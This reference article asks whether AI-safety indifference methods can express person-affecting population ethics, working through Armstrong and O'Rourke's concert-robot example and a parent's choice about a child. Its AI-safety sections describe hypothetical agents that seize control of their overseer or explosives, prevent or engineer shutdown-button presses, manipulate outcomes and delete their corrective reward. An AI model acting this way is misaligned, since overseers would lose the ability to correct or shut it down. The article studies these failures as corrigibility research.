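# Can indifference methods give person-affecting population ethics a consistent utility function?

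## The question and the ideas it rests on

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting who will ever live and how many people will. For example, a couple decides whether to have another child. A hospital divides scarce treatment between the young, who may go on to have children, and the old, who will not. A government decides how much to spend on slowing climate change, which could reduce the number of people the Earth can sustain. In *Population axiology*, Hilary Greaves uses cases like these to show why moral theories need to rank outcomes from better to worse, including outcomes in which different people exist. She argues that even theories with strict rules about what one may do need such a ranking, because no plausible theory ignores the goodness of outcomes altogether.

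The simplest candidate is classical utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by total welfare, where welfare is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. On this ranking, adding a happy person improves the world if everybody else is left as they were. If the addition makes the world better, there is presumably some moral reason to make it. That reason may be weak, and it need not amount to a duty to have children, but many people deny that there is any such reason. Jan Narveson gave their position its best-known wording in 1973: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people."

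Philosophers call views in this spirit person-affecting. According to Elliott Thornley's *A fission problem for person-affecting views* (2024), the many versions share the claim that the moral importance of a person's welfare depends on when that person exists, or on whether she exists in fact, in every case or only possibly. They typically imply that, other things being equal, nobody ever has to create extra people.

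### The question on LessWrong

*Can indifference methods redeem person-affecting views?* (Krueger, 2019), posted on the web forum LessWrong on 12 November 2019, proposed a way to express the person-affecting view mathematically. David Scott Krueger, a researcher in AI alignment and safety, summed up the view as classical utilitarianism plus indifference to creating or destroying people, though he called this summary uninformed. He also granted that person-affecting views look problematic and are hard to support.

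Krueger suggested borrowing a tool from AI safety. Indifference methods change an artificial agent's reward to remove its motive to cause or prevent some chosen event. *All the indifference designs* describes the standard set-up, in which the event is the press of a button that switches the agent from one reward to another. Krueger thought the same methods might express indifference to whether a person comes into existence. More generally, he noted that one can work backwards from any policy, meaning a complete plan of behaviour, to a reward function that fits it. The resulting view might still have highly counter-intuitive consequences, but it would at least be coherent. He asked whether the idea worked and whether ethicists would find it interesting. The reply he received raised two difficulties: such a function would ignore some improvements, and a later self might draw up a different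 function.

Krueger's summary is right that indifference to creating people is central to the view, but "destroying" overstates it. Population ethicists usually compare whole histories, from the remote past to the remote future, and count each person's welfare over her entire life. Killing someone differs from never creating her, because she still exists in the resulting history, with a shorter and normally worse life. Anyone who counts the welfare of existing people therefore has a reason to regard her death as a loss, and most defenders of person-affecting views do.

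Person-affecting views differ on whether other gains can outweigh that loss. *Repugnance and replacement*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that many of them would in principle endorse killing people against their will and replacing them with far better-off beings, even if the victims would have had excellent lives. The exceptions it lists include views that count only people alive now, and narrow views that count only people who will exist whatever happens. On these views, the replacements' welfare doesn't count, so nothing they enjoy can make up for what the victims lose. The indifference therefore applies to creating people but not to killing them.

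### Ann, Bea and the utility function

Two people are enough to state the problem. Ann exists. Bea is a child she might have. An outcome can be written as a pair of welfare levels, Ann's first and Bea's second, and there are three outcomes to compare:

- no child: (10, none)
- Bea at 3: (10, 3)
- Bea at 8: (10, 8)

Ann's welfare is 10 in each outcome, so any difference in value between the outcomes has to come from Bea. Zero on the scale marks the point at which a life becomes worth living, and both of Bea's possible lives are above it, the first modestly and the second comfortably. "None" in (10, none) means that Bea never exists and so has no welfare level, whereas a 0 would mean that she exists and her life is exactly at the threshold.

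The numbers rest on the assumption that welfare can be added across people. Some philosophers would give extra weight to the worse off, or to equality. Greaves makes the same assumption in her survey for simplicity, and thinks much of the discussion would be the same without it.

Each pair is shorthand for a world-history, which is everything that happens in one possible course of events, including the agent's own acts. A utility function gives every such outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes and the same number for equally good ones. Unlike welfare, which belongs to a person, utility belongs to a whole outcome and represents how the agent, or a moral theory, ranks that outcome against others. Classical utilitarianism calculates utility by adding up people's welfare, which gives 10 for no child, 13 for Bea at 3 and 18 for Bea at 8. Other rules would give other numbers,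 and a utility function doesn't have to depend on welfare at all.

The definition does impose two conditions on the ranking. The ranking must be complete: of any two outcomes, one is better or they are equally good. This follows because any two ordinary numbers are either equal or one is larger. It must also be transitive, which means that whenever A ranks no lower than B and B ranks no lower than C, A ranks no lower than C. Suppose someone preferred Bea at 8 to Bea at 3, Bea at 3 to no child, and no child to Bea at 8. No assignment of numbers could represent those preferences, since the number for Bea at 8 would have to be larger than itself. Nor could numbers represent the attitude of someone who held that Bea at 3 and no child simply cannot be compared. For a finite list of outcomes the reverse also holds, and any complete and transitive ranking has a utility function: start at the bottom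 and count upwards, giving ties the same number. (Infinite lists need a further technical condition.)

The value a utility function assigns depends only on the outcome, which matters a good deal for person-affecting views. Within a single utility function, (10, 8) has the same value whichever other outcomes are available and whenever someone evaluates it.

### Whose welfare counts

The most direct way to turn a person-affecting view into a ranking is to choose a set of people, called the counted people, and add up their welfare. Everyone else's welfare doesn't affect the total. Versions of the view differ over who is counted.

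The present-people view, which philosophers call presentism, counts only people alive when the choice is made, so it counts Ann but not Bea. The view is simple to apply, but according to Greaves it has few serious defenders, if any. An obvious reason is that it ranks two policies as equally good whenever nobody now alive is affected, even if one would lead to a future population living in bliss and the other to an entirely different population living in hell.

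The necessary-people view, or necessitarianism, counts only people who will exist whichever option is chosen. It is a more popular position, and Greaves reports that David Heyd explicitly advocates it and that Peter Singer discusses it sympathetically as the "prior existence view". When Ann is choosing among all three outcomes, the necessary-people view counts Ann but not Bea, because Bea doesn't exist in one of them. The present-people view gives the same result.

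If Bea's birth next year is already certain, having no child is no longer an option, and the only open question is whether she will live at level 3 or level 8. The present-people view still leaves her out, because she is not a present person. But she will exist whichever option is chosen, which makes her a necessary person, so the necessary-people view now counts her in full. It ranks (10, 8) above (10, 3), whereas it ranked them equally when having no child was also an option. Greaves calls this choice-set dependence and regards it as arguably a deep problem, though some of the philosophers she cites think it may be a virtue. In either case, a utility function gives (10, 8) only one number, so a necessary-people utility function has to be defined for a particular set of options, and a new set may need a new function.

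There is also actualism, perhaps the most popular approach of this list-making kind, on which the people who count are those who in fact exist at some point in history. If Ann has Bea, Bea counts, and if she does not, Bea does not. The ranking therefore depends on which outcome comes about, and an agent who has yet to choose cannot simply read off a list of counted people beforehand. The present-people and necessary-people views do supply a list at the moment of choice, which makes them the natural candidates for Krueger's proposal. (Other person-affecting theories do without a list. Some aim to minimise the harm people suffer compared with the best life they could have had, and some refuse to compare outcomes containing different people.)

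### Neutrality and Pareto

*Person-affecting intuitions can often be money pumped*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, states the two claims in Narveson's slogan. The first is that improving a person's welfare is good if she will definitely exist. The second is that bringing a person who does not yet exist into existence is neutral. Taken literally, these claims are not enough to rank all three outcomes of Ann's decision. Bea is not certain to exist, so the first claim does not cover the difference between a life at 3 and a life at 8, and the second covers only the difference between her not existing and her existing.

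The second claim, neutrality, is that adding a person with a life worth living makes the world neither better nor worse, provided that nobody else's welfare changes. The claim is limited to lives worth living because many people who find neutrality attractive still think it is bad to create someone whose life would be nothing but suffering. Both of Bea's possible lives are above zero, so neutrality implies that (10, 3) and (10, 8) are each neither better nor worse than (10, none).

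"Neither better nor worse" can mean two things. It can mean that the outcomes are equally good, which Greaves calls the Principle of Equal Existence. Or it can mean that they are not comparable in overall goodness, so that neither is better and they are not equally good. A utility function requires completeness, which rules out the second reading. Every outcome has a number, so if neither of two outcomes is better, their numbers must be the same.

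The other principle is Pareto. In the version used here, if the same people exist in two outcomes, and one is better for someone and worse for no one, then that outcome is better. For example, (10, 8) is better than (10, 3) because Bea fares better and Ann fares equally well. The principle doesn't rank either outcome against (10, none), because Bea doesn't exist there.

### What "consistent" can mean

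Krueger hoped for a mathematically coherent or consistent version of the person-affecting view. He could have meant at least three things by this, and a construction that achieves one may not achieve the others.

The least demanding requirement is a single complete and transitive ranking at a given time, which is all that having a utility function amounts to. This excludes cycles and gaps, but the ranking need not be sensible, so someone who ranked world-histories purely by Ann's height would satisfy it.

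A stronger demand is that the ranking stay the same over time. Changing a ranking after learning something need not be inconsistent. The problem is a preference reversal, in which an agent ranks two options one way now and the other way later without having learned anything new. An agent could have one utility function on Monday and another on Tuesday, with no cycles or gaps in its preferences on either day, yet it might pay on Tuesday to undo what it had paid for on Monday. This demand matters for the present-people view because the list of people alive at the moment of choice grows with every birth.

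Agreement with the Pareto principle is a different kind of requirement, because it concerns the content of the ranking. A utility function that always gave (10, 3) and (10, 8) the same value would involve no mathematical error. A critic who called it inconsistent would mean that it conflicts with a moral principle that is very hard to give up. Accepting Pareto does not guarantee a utility function either. Someone could fully accept it but decline to rank outcomes with different people against each other, and so have no view on whether Ann's having Bea would be better, worse or just as good.

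## The concert robot: how indifference methods work

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed the first indifference method in *Utility indifference* (2010). He imagined a person ready to blow up an artificial agent at the slightest sign of betrayal. A capable agent would get around this threat by taking control of the explosives, or of the person, before doing anything suspicious. Armstrong proposed changing the agent's utility function so that being blown up counted the same as surviving, while leaving its other goals unchanged.

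In his construction, the explosives depend on a random event X, such as a quantum measurement. X comes out as 1 with probability p and as 0 otherwise, and the explosives go off only on a 1. Now sort the possible world-histories into groups, putting two histories together if they are identical up to the moment of X. Within a group, let U₁ be the average utility of the histories in which X comes out as 1, and U₀ the average for those in which it comes out as 0, with likelier histories weighing more. The new utility function v leaves the X = 0 histories as they were and adjusts each X = 1 history:

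v = u − U₁ + U₀

If the X = 1 histories in some group have an average utility of 2 and the X = 0 histories average 10, the method adds 8 to the utility of every X = 1 history. Both sets then average 10, so the agent gains nothing by making either result more likely. Its decisions before X are the same whatever p is, so the designers can set p very close to 1 without giving it a reason to interfere.

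*AI indifference through utility manipulation*, Armstrong's LessWrong post on the idea, describes an agent whose attempt to take over fails 1 per cent of the time if it ignores the human observer, and 2 per cent of the time if it also takes control of the observer. An ordinary agent would accept the extra risk to escape the explosives. An indifferent agent gains nothing from controlling the observer, so it leaves the observer free to blow it up.

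The grouping of histories addresses an objection from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Armstrong had first thought of averaging separately over all the X = 1 histories and all the X = 0 histories. For example, there might be four equally likely histories, two with X = 0 and utilities of 2 and 0, and two with X = 1 and utilities of 0 and 0. The averages are 1 and 0, so the adjustment raises both X = 1 histories to 1. But if the agent then learns something that rules out the second history of each pair, it compares 2 with 1 and is no longer indifferent. Grouping only histories that the agent cannot tell apart before X prevents this, because nothing it learns before X can rule out just part of a group.

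### A robot at the door and at the bar

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) collects several such methods and illustrates them all with one example. A concert venue sells alcohol, which it may not serve to anyone under 18. A robot at the entrance decides who gets a wristband saying "18 AND OVER". Later in the evening, the same robot serves drinks at the bar.

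A single attendee is equally likely to be an adult or a teenager. The robot can see whether the attendee looks mature, which correctly indicates their age group two times out of three. It can give a wristband, refuse one, or ask for ID, which shows for certain whether the attendee is an adult. Afterwards, there is a 1 per cent chance that a human checks the attendee's ID and corrects the robot's decision if it was wrong.

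A reward is a number that the agent tries to make as large as possible on average. At the door, the robot loses 1 if it asks for ID, because this inconveniences the customer, and loses 1 if a human has to correct its decision. At the bar, it gains 1 for serving a drink to someone with a wristband, loses 1 for serving someone without one, and gets 0 if it serves nobody.

If the door reward were the only one, the robot would sort people honestly, giving wristbands to those who look mature and refusing the others. Asking for ID would always reduce its reward by 1. Going by looks would reduce it by only 1/300 on average, because the robot is penalized only if it is wrong (a 1/3 chance) and a human checks (a 1/100 chance).

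The bar reward spoils this. Under honest sorting, half of the attendees end up with a wristband, and each of those is worth one drink:

−1/300 + 1/2 = 149/300, or about 0.50

If the robot gives everyone a wristband, a human catches it only when the attendee is a teenager and happens to be checked, which has a probability of 1/2 × 1/100 = 1/200. In that case it loses 1 and sells no drink. Otherwise it loses nothing at the door and gains 1 at the bar:

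(1/200 × −1) + (199/200 × 1) = 99/100

So the robot gives everybody a wristband. Making drinks less rewarding would prevent this only if the reward for a drink fell below 1/297 of the penalty for a mistake, because only then would honest sorting yield more reward. The designers would have to recalculate this threshold for every venue, and they might not be able to calculate it at all for a complicated reward. Indifference methods are meant to work even when designers don't know the threshold.

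The problem arises because the robot's reward depends on an event that it can bring about. Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event unriggable if, whatever has happened so far, its probability is the same under every policy the agent might follow. Having a wristband is therefore riggable, as is Bea's birth, since Ann decides whether Bea is born. An attendee's age is unriggable because the robot can learn about it but can't influence it. Suppose an attendee who looks mature is an adult with probability 2/3. Asking for ID will move that probability to 1 two-thirds of the time and to 0 the rest of the time, so the average is still 2/3. When a reward depends on unriggable events, the agent has nothing to gain by trying to influence them.

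### Rewarding what would have happened

The policy counterfactual replaces an event the robot can rig with a related event it can't. The original event, X, is that the attendee has a wristband. The new event, Y, is that the attendee would have had one if the robot had followed some fixed default policy. If that policy is to check everyone's ID, adults would have wristbands and teenagers would not, so Y is equivalent to the attendee being an adult.

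In general, the calculation goes through every state s in which the world might have started. It multiplies the probability of that state, given the history h that the agent has observed, by the probability that X would have followed from it under the default policy π₀:

I_Y(h) = Σ P(s | h) × P(X | s, π₀)

The result, I_Y, is a number between 0 and 1. The policy that the agent actually follows appears nowhere on the right-hand side, which is why Y is unriggable. Armstrong and O'Rourke then mix two rewards in proportion:

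R(Y) = I_Y R₀ + (1 − I_Y) R₁

Serving a drink earns the robot +1 under R₀ and −1 under R₁. If the attendee is an adult with probability q, serving a drink is worth q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. That is 1/3 for someone who looks mature, so the robot serves them, and −1/3 for someone who doesn't, so it declines. Giving a wristband to someone who looks too young no longer earns anything at the bar, and it doubles the expected penalty at the door from 1/300 to 2/300. The wristband decision can still affect what the robot learns, since a penalty reveals the attendee's true age, but Armstrong and O'Rourke show that this small effect also favours honest sorting.

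The default policy need not be a good one. Checking everyone's ID would earn the robot −1 on average, and the robot never actually does it. But the result depends heavily on which default the designers pick. If they chose "give everyone a wristband", nearly every teenager would count as someone who would have had one, and the robot would serve them all. The method doesn't identify the right default. Several designs in *All the indifference designs* need a similar choice. They start from a default probability that the button will be pressed, which the designers either fix at the outset or update only on observations, never on the agent's own actions.

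Another limitation is that the real wristband no longer determines the robot's reward. If the venue wanted its staff to control the robot by putting wristbands on people and taking them off, rewarding it for a hypothetical wristband would defeat that purpose. For such cases, Armstrong and O'Rourke offer a causal counterfactual, which uses a pair of unriggable events chosen so that the actual wristband still guides what the robot does at the bar. Here, the two events are a human check that finds a valid ID and a human check that finds none.

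### Acting as if something will never happen

Designers may instead want an agent to behave as though some event Z were impossible. They could try giving it a false belief, but Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, warned that planting factual errors in a very capable agent could have unpredictable and dangerous effects. Effective disbelief gets the same behaviour by changing the reward and leaving the beliefs accurate. It pays a constant c whenever Z happens and the ordinary reward R otherwise:

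R′ = I_Z c + (1 − I_Z) R

Here I_Z is 1 if Z happens and 0 if it doesn't. To see why this works, imagine a coin toss in which the agent receives the same fixed amount on heads, whatever it has done. Heads then makes no difference to its choice, and it will bet on tails at any odds, exactly as it would if it were certain of tails. In symbols, its expected reward is

P(Z) × c + (1 − P(Z)) × (expected R if Z does not happen)

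If Z is unriggable, the agent cannot change P(Z). Since c is also fixed, the agent's actions affect only the expectation in the final bracket. The theorem needs Z to be unriggable because an agent that could influence Z would also compare c with what it could get otherwise, and a large c would give it a reason to make Z happen.

Let Z be the event that no human checks the attendee's ID, which happens 99 times out of 100, and set c to zero. The robot then acts as if a check were certain. Giving a wristband to someone who looks too young now carries an expected penalty of 2/3, compared with 1/3 for refusing and 1 for asking to see ID. The robot can't make up for this penalty at the bar, because in the cases that still affect its choice, a human will have removed any teenager's wristband. It therefore goes back to sorting attendees honestly, even though it knows a check is unlikely.

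### Seamless transition and the corrective reward

The remaining method deals with a change in the agent's own goals. Suppose the designers want an agent to maximise one reward, R, up to some time, and a different reward, R′, from then on. An agent that sees the change coming will normally prepare for it, or try to stop it. Armstrong and O'Rourke prevent this with a corrective reward, a one-off payment at the moment of the change:

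C = V\*(R) − V(R′)

V\*(R) is the most the agent could expect under the old reward, R, from its situation when the change happens. V(R′) is what it expects under the new reward, R′, given how it will actually behave. Adding V\*(R) compensates the agent for giving up R, and subtracting V(R′) removes whatever it would gain from R′.

In the concert example, the robot cares only about its door reward while it is at the door, and only about its bar reward afterwards. It can be in any of four situations when it moves to the bar.

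| After the door | Door reward so far | Expected bar reward | Corrective reward | Bar plus corrective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wristband, no penalty | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| No wristband, no penalty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wristband restored by a human, penalty | −1 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Wristband removed by a human, penalty | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The last column always matches the door reward. Extra wristbands still lead to extra drinks, but the corrective reward cancels the gain in advance. At the door, giving everyone a wristband therefore has an expected value of −1/200, while honest sorting has −1/300, so the robot sorts honestly. Once the robot reaches the bar, the corrective reward is fixed, and the robot can earn more only by serving people with wristbands.

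Theorem 17 of the paper states the general result that the agent's policy is optimal for R until the change and optimal for R′ afterwards. The proof works because, before the change, the agent expects V(R′) from the new reward plus V\*(R) − V(R′) from the compensatory reward, which add up to V\*(R). The agent therefore plans as if R would last forever.

In the paper, an ordinary reward is a function that gives each complete history a number, much like a utility function. This method differs slightly from the others because the corrective reward also depends on what the agent expects and on the policy it will follow, so Armstrong and O'Rourke call R′ + C a pseudo-reward.

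Armstrong had already set out the idea in 2015, for an agent that switches from utility function u to utility function v when it receives a signal. The signal passes through a random process that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The agent's compensatory reward is the expected value of u if the signal is blocked, minus the expected value of v if it gets through. In *Indifference and compensatory rewards* (2017), Armstrong suggested that all indifference results could be seen as compensatory rewards of this kind, equal to the difference between what the agent expects before and after a change in its reward or policy. Sometimes the difference is zero. For instance, certain learning algorithms estimate the value of an action without regard to the policy the agent is following, so interrupting them doesn't disturb what they learn and requires no compensation.

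The original scheme covered only a single change to the agent itself, at a single moment. Armstrong (2019), in *Indifference*, extended it to repeated changes and multiple agents. In his example, two self-driving cars train for a race on a track with patches of ice. When a car skids, a human brakes it remotely, and a corrective reward keeps that car from learning to avoid ice. But the other car can still learn to push it onto the ice. If the second car has a 40 per cent chance of winning, forcing an interruption raises that to 100 per cent. Armstrong's extended scheme adds 0.6 to the reward of the car on the ice and subtracts 0.6 from its rival's, so neither gains from the interruption. The calculation requires a lot of information about every agent involved, and David Manheim objected in a comment that a new agent could disrupt the scheme.

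### Weaknesses

An agent that acts as if a change were not coming will not prepare for it. The concert robot would not spend a second at the door chilling the drinks it is about to be rewarded for serving. Armstrong acknowledged in 2015 that his agent would sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain now, and said that indifference requires this.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) showed in *Corrigibility* how serious the consequences can be for an agent with a shutdown button. They added a compensating term of the same form to its utility function, and proved that before the button is pressed the agent behaves exactly as if nobody would ever press it. Suppose the agent is writing software to run heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machinery obey the shutdown command takes any effort at all, the agent won't do it, however much damage the machinery might do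 after a shutdown. The compensating term rises with whatever the agent achieves in its normal work and makes up for any loss on the shutdown side.

The same agent has a reason to "manage the news". Suppose that it gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so its expected utility is 5 if it only watches the coin. It could instead build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected utility in the unpressed case is 10. The agent receives the same 10 if the button is pressed, so it builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't change the chance of heads.

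A commenter on Armstrong's LessWrong post had tried a similar trick against his version, in which the agent has a lottery ticket and commits to dying if the ticket loses. Armstrong answered that his adjustment compares only histories that are identical up to X. By the time X happens, the lottery is already lost in both, so dying gives the agent no more utility than losing and surviving would have. The commenter accepted this. The reply works only because the agent cannot control X, and it doesn't fix another fault. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent built to Armstrong's design still acts as if it had false beliefs, and so takes bad gambles.

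Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that the corrective reward scheme "isn't stable", because an agent that deleted the corrective reward would neither gain nor lose any expected reward, and so has no motive to keep it. They suggest cancelling slightly less than all of the later reward, by multiplying V(R′) by 1 − ε for some small ε. The agent then keeps a small stake in its future goal, and they think it would probably still behave as Theorem 17 describes. For the concert robot, honest sorting remains the better policy as long as ε is below 1/297. A commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out a more general danger. An agent that updates its utility function with each new piece of information is open to a money pump, meaning a series of trades, each acceptable to it at the time, that leaves it worse off than if it had made none.

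Recent work has not removed these difficulties. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues that, in a class of environments where the agent can tamper with its own reward, no single reward function can satisfy all five requirements that Soares and colleagues set for a safe shutdown button. Indifference was supposed to secure two of those requirements, that the agent not prevent the button press and that it not cause it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the requirement that the agent not cause the press, arguing that an agent might rightly encourage its own shutdown if its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still describes how to build an agent that is stably indifferent to correction as an unsolved design problem.

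## Ann and the child she might have: building the function

Nobody in the LessWrong thread wrote down the function that Krueger proposed, but Ann's decision is simple enough to try it on. The constructions and arithmetic below are this reference's own. They apply the methods that Armstrong and O'Rourke designed for artificial agents to the choice between no child, Bea at 3 and Bea at 8.

### Counting only Ann

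The simplest function puts Ann on the list of counted people and leaves Bea off it:

U = Ann's welfare

All three outcomes score 10. Ann has no reason to have Bea and no reason not to, so she may do either. *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* (2024) defines person-affecting views by this verdict.

The tie holds only if Ann fares equally well in every outcome. If raising Bea would lower Ann to 9, then (9, 8) scores 9 and having no child is better. If Ann would enjoy motherhood and rise to 11, having Bea is better. The function also gives Bea's two possible lives the same score, which is the first difficulty Krueger's respondent raised.

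### Counting Bea by default

The policy counterfactual makes Bea's place on the list depend on whether she would have existed if Ann had followed some default policy. Let q be the probability that she would. The method then mixes two rewards in proportion to q. One is Ann's welfare plus Bea's, with a 0 for Bea if she never exists, and the other is Ann's welfare alone:

q × (Ann + Bea) + (1 − q) × Ann

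This simplifies to

U = Ann + q × Bea

If the default is to have no children, q is 0 and the function is the fixed list again. If the default is to have Bea and nothing can go wrong, q is 1 and the outcomes get their classical utilitarian scores of 10, 13 and 18. If the default is to toss a coin, q is 1/2 and the outcomes score 10, 11.5 and 14.

Setting q to 1 produces a strong preference for having Bea instead of the indifference Krueger wanted. Ann would let her own welfare fall from 10 to 3 to have Bea at welfare 8, since (3, 8) scores 11 and having no child scores 10.

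The indifference method removes Ann's motive to manipulate whether Bea counts, because nothing Ann does can change q. It does not make her indifferent to Bea's birth, because if Bea does count, the welfare she would enjoy is a reason to create her. The concert robot had no similar reason to hand out wristbands, since a wristband had no value in itself under either of the rewards in its mixture.

The result therefore depends on the choice of default. The concert's designers could judge a default by how well it sorted adults from teenagers, because the law specified whom they could serve, but Ann has no such standard. A person-affecting theorist will choose "no children" as the default, which amounts to deciding that Bea doesn't count, while a classical utilitarian will choose "have Bea", which amounts to deciding that she does. The method gives neither of them a reason to reconsider.

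Ann could look for a more neutral default, such as what most couples in her position do. Suppose most try for a child for a year. There is an 80 per cent chance that Ann can conceive, and if she can, a year of trying succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Then q is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, and Bea at 8 scores 15.76. If a test shows that Ann can conceive, q rises to 0.9 and Bea at 8 scores 17.2. Bea's welfare now carries a quarter more weight because of a fact about Ann's fertility, which has no obvious bearing on how much Bea's welfare matters.

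Bea is also a particular person, and few defaults would produce her. Koehler, Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Hilary Greaves on Pascal's mugging, strong longtermism*, point out that the exact chain of events that led to your conception would very probably not have happened without the First World War. Similarly, if Ann's default is to have a child next year, she will probably have one, but that child is very unlikely to be Bea. On a strict reading, q is then close to 0 for every possible child, and the function leaves them all out. q can be near 1 only if "Bea" means whichever child Ann has next.

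Ann can't use Armstrong and O'Rourke's causal counterfactual, their other way of handling an event that the agent can rig. It requires some chance that an event beyond her control will settle the matter, as a human ID check did at the concert. If the decision is entirely hers, there is no such event.

### Scoring a person who never exists

With q at 1, having no child scores 10 because the function uses a 0 for Bea. A life exactly at the threshold, (10, 0), also scores 10. The function therefore already involves a comparison between existing and never existing, because it ranks Bea's absence equal to a life at the threshold and below a life at 3.

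A utility function has to assign some number to Bea's absence, but no single number makes both of her possible lives neutral. If her absence scored 3, having no child would tie with Bea at 3 but lose to Bea at 8. If it scored 8, having no child would tie with Bea at 8 but beat Bea at 3.

A classical utilitarian can treat the 0 as a bookkeeping convention, since without Bea there is no welfare of hers to add. The 0 is harder to justify for anyone who thinks that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *The value of existence*, call this principle the Person Affecting Restriction. Ann is equally well off with or without Bea, so under this principle, if (10, 3) is better than (10, none), it must be better for Bea. That means existing must be better for her than never existing.

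Philosophers disagree about whether that can be true. John Broome argues that it can't. If living were better for Bea than never living, then never living would have been worse for her. But if she had never lived, there would have been no Bea for it to be worse for. The economist Partha Dasgupta similarly denies that the zero on the welfare scale comes from a comparison with non-existence, because the unborn "aren't a class of people".

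Melinda Roberts, by contrast, gives people who never exist a welfare of zero. She reasons that such a person has no properties, and that an empty set of properties adds up to zero. Matthew Adler tentatively takes a similar position. This would supply the value the formula needs, but Arrhenius and Rabinowicz find it nonsensical. In their view, only someone who exists can have a welfare level, even zero.

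Arrhenius and Rabinowicz still think that existing can be better for Bea than never existing. This claim relates two states of affairs and a person, and the relation can hold only if the person exists. So her life can be better for her if she is born, but nothing is better or worse for her if she isn't, and Broome's absurd conclusion doesn't follow. As a test, they imagine a guardian angel who cares only about what is good for the person in its charge. Bea's angel would prefer a life at 3 to no life, and no life to a life of suffering, without having to say how well off Bea is when she doesn't exist. But this gives Ann only an order of preference, whereas the function needs a quantity to add to her 10, and setting non-existence at exactly 0 is a further step.

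Greaves and Cusbert (2021), in *Comparing existence and non-existence*, argue that a standard argument against these comparisons would also rule out comparisons everyone accepts. Its premises are that nothing can be better for a person in a world where she doesn't exist, and that a comparison of this kind is true either in every possible world or in none. In the world where Ann has no child, Bea doesn't exist, so it can't be true there that a life at 8 is better for her than a life at 3. By the second premise, it then isn't true in any world, even one where she exists. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2015), in *On the social and personal value of existence*, go further than Arrhenius and Rabinowicz and hold that never existing can be worse for someone who would have had a good life.

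Greaves is sympathetic to comparing existence with non-existence. She told Koehler and colleagues that if being born with a good life is better for people than not being born, it is very hard to avoid something like totalism, the ranking by total welfare. She also said that those who accept the comparison will give people who never exist zero welfare, so leaving them out of a total makes no difference. The scores of 10, 13 and 18 are based on the same reasoning. Someone who wants to remain indifferent to Bea's birth can set q to 0, so that the 0 for her absence has no effect.

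### Disbelieving in the birth

If Ann applies effective disbelief to Bea's birth and the ordinary reward is Ann's welfare, then having no child scores 10, and Bea at 3 and Bea at 8 both score the constant c.

The constant replaces Ann's welfare as well as Bea's. If c is 10, all three outcomes tie, which looks like the neutrality Krueger wanted. But (2, 8) also scores 10, so the function would be indifferent even if having Bea ruined Ann's health. No person-affecting view implies this, because Ann exists and her welfare counts.

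Nor does the method make Ann act as if Bea could never be born. The theorem behind it requires an unriggable event, and Bea's birth is Ann's own choice. If she has Bea with probability p, her expected score is

p × c + (1 − p) × 10

If c is 12, she does best by making the birth certain. If c is 0, she does best by preventing it, and would even choose a childless life at 1 rather than (10, 8). She is indifferent only if c is exactly 10, so the designer has to work out in advance how well Ann's life would go without Bea, which indifference methods were supposed to make unnecessary.

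Suppose instead that the birth had a 99 per cent chance of happening whatever Ann did. The theorem would then apply, and Ann would plan for the remaining 1 per cent. She would choose a small treat for herself over a large benefit for Bea. If the birth were certain, every plan would score c, so the function could not rank them. Effective disbelief affects which possibilities Ann plans for, whereas a person-affecting view concerns whose welfare matters.

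### Paying for the change at birth

The corrective reward lets Ann's goals change when Bea is born. Before the birth, she cares only about her own welfare, and afterwards she cares about the total of hers and Bea's. The reward is given once, at the birth, and equals the best she could expect under the old goal minus what she expects under the new one. It is added to her utility score and doesn't affect anyone's welfare.

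If Bea can expect a life at 3, the payment is 10 − 13 = −3. If she can expect a life at 8, it is 10 − 18 = −8. If Ann has no child, both goals give 10 and the payment is 0. Adding the payment makes each total 10, so all three outcomes tie beforehand.

The payment is fixed once the child is born, so it doesn't offset later changes in the child's welfare. Suppose Bea is born with an expected welfare of 3, and an unforeseen treatment then becomes available that would raise it to 8. Ann's total is 13 − 3 = 10 without the treatment and 18 − 3 = 15 with it, so she would give up almost 5 units of her own welfare to provide it.

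The same welfare levels can therefore receive different scores. If Ann expected Bea to live at 8 from the start, (10, 8) scores 10, but if Bea's good fortune came as a surprise, it scores 15. We could assign a single number to each outcome only if its description included what Ann expected when Bea was born.

Another complication arises when caring for Bea lowers Ann's own welfare. Suppose Ann can foresee that, after the birth, she will be able to give up 1 unit of her welfare to raise Bea's from 3 to 8. She will do so, because (9, 8) totals 17 and (10, 3) only 13. Under her old goal she would have kept that unit, so the most she could have expected was 10. The compensatory reward is therefore 10 − 17 = −7, which brings the total back to 10. This makes Ann indifferent beforehand to having Bea, although she will end up at 9. The fixed list scores the same outcome at 9 and so favours having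 no child. To match it, the compensatory reward would have to subtract only Bea's expected welfare, which is 8, and this departs from Armstrong and O'Rourke's formula.

The scores under all four constructions are as follows.

| Construction | No child | Bea at 3 | Bea at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Default policy, q = 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Default policy, q = 1/2 | 10 | 11.5 | 14 |
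| Default policy, q = 1 | 10 | 13 | 18 |
| Effective disbelief | 10 | c | c |
| Corrective reward, before the birth | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Corrective reward, after the birth (leaving out the fixed payment) | not an option | 13 | 18 |

The fixed list matches the present-people view, and also the necessary-people view as long as Ann can choose to have no child. If Bea will exist whatever Ann does, q is 1 under every available default, and the default-policy function counts Bea in full, as the necessary-people view does. Intermediate values of q weight each person's welfare by how likely that person was to exist under the default, which none of the standard views does. Effective disbelief doesn't match any person-affecting view.

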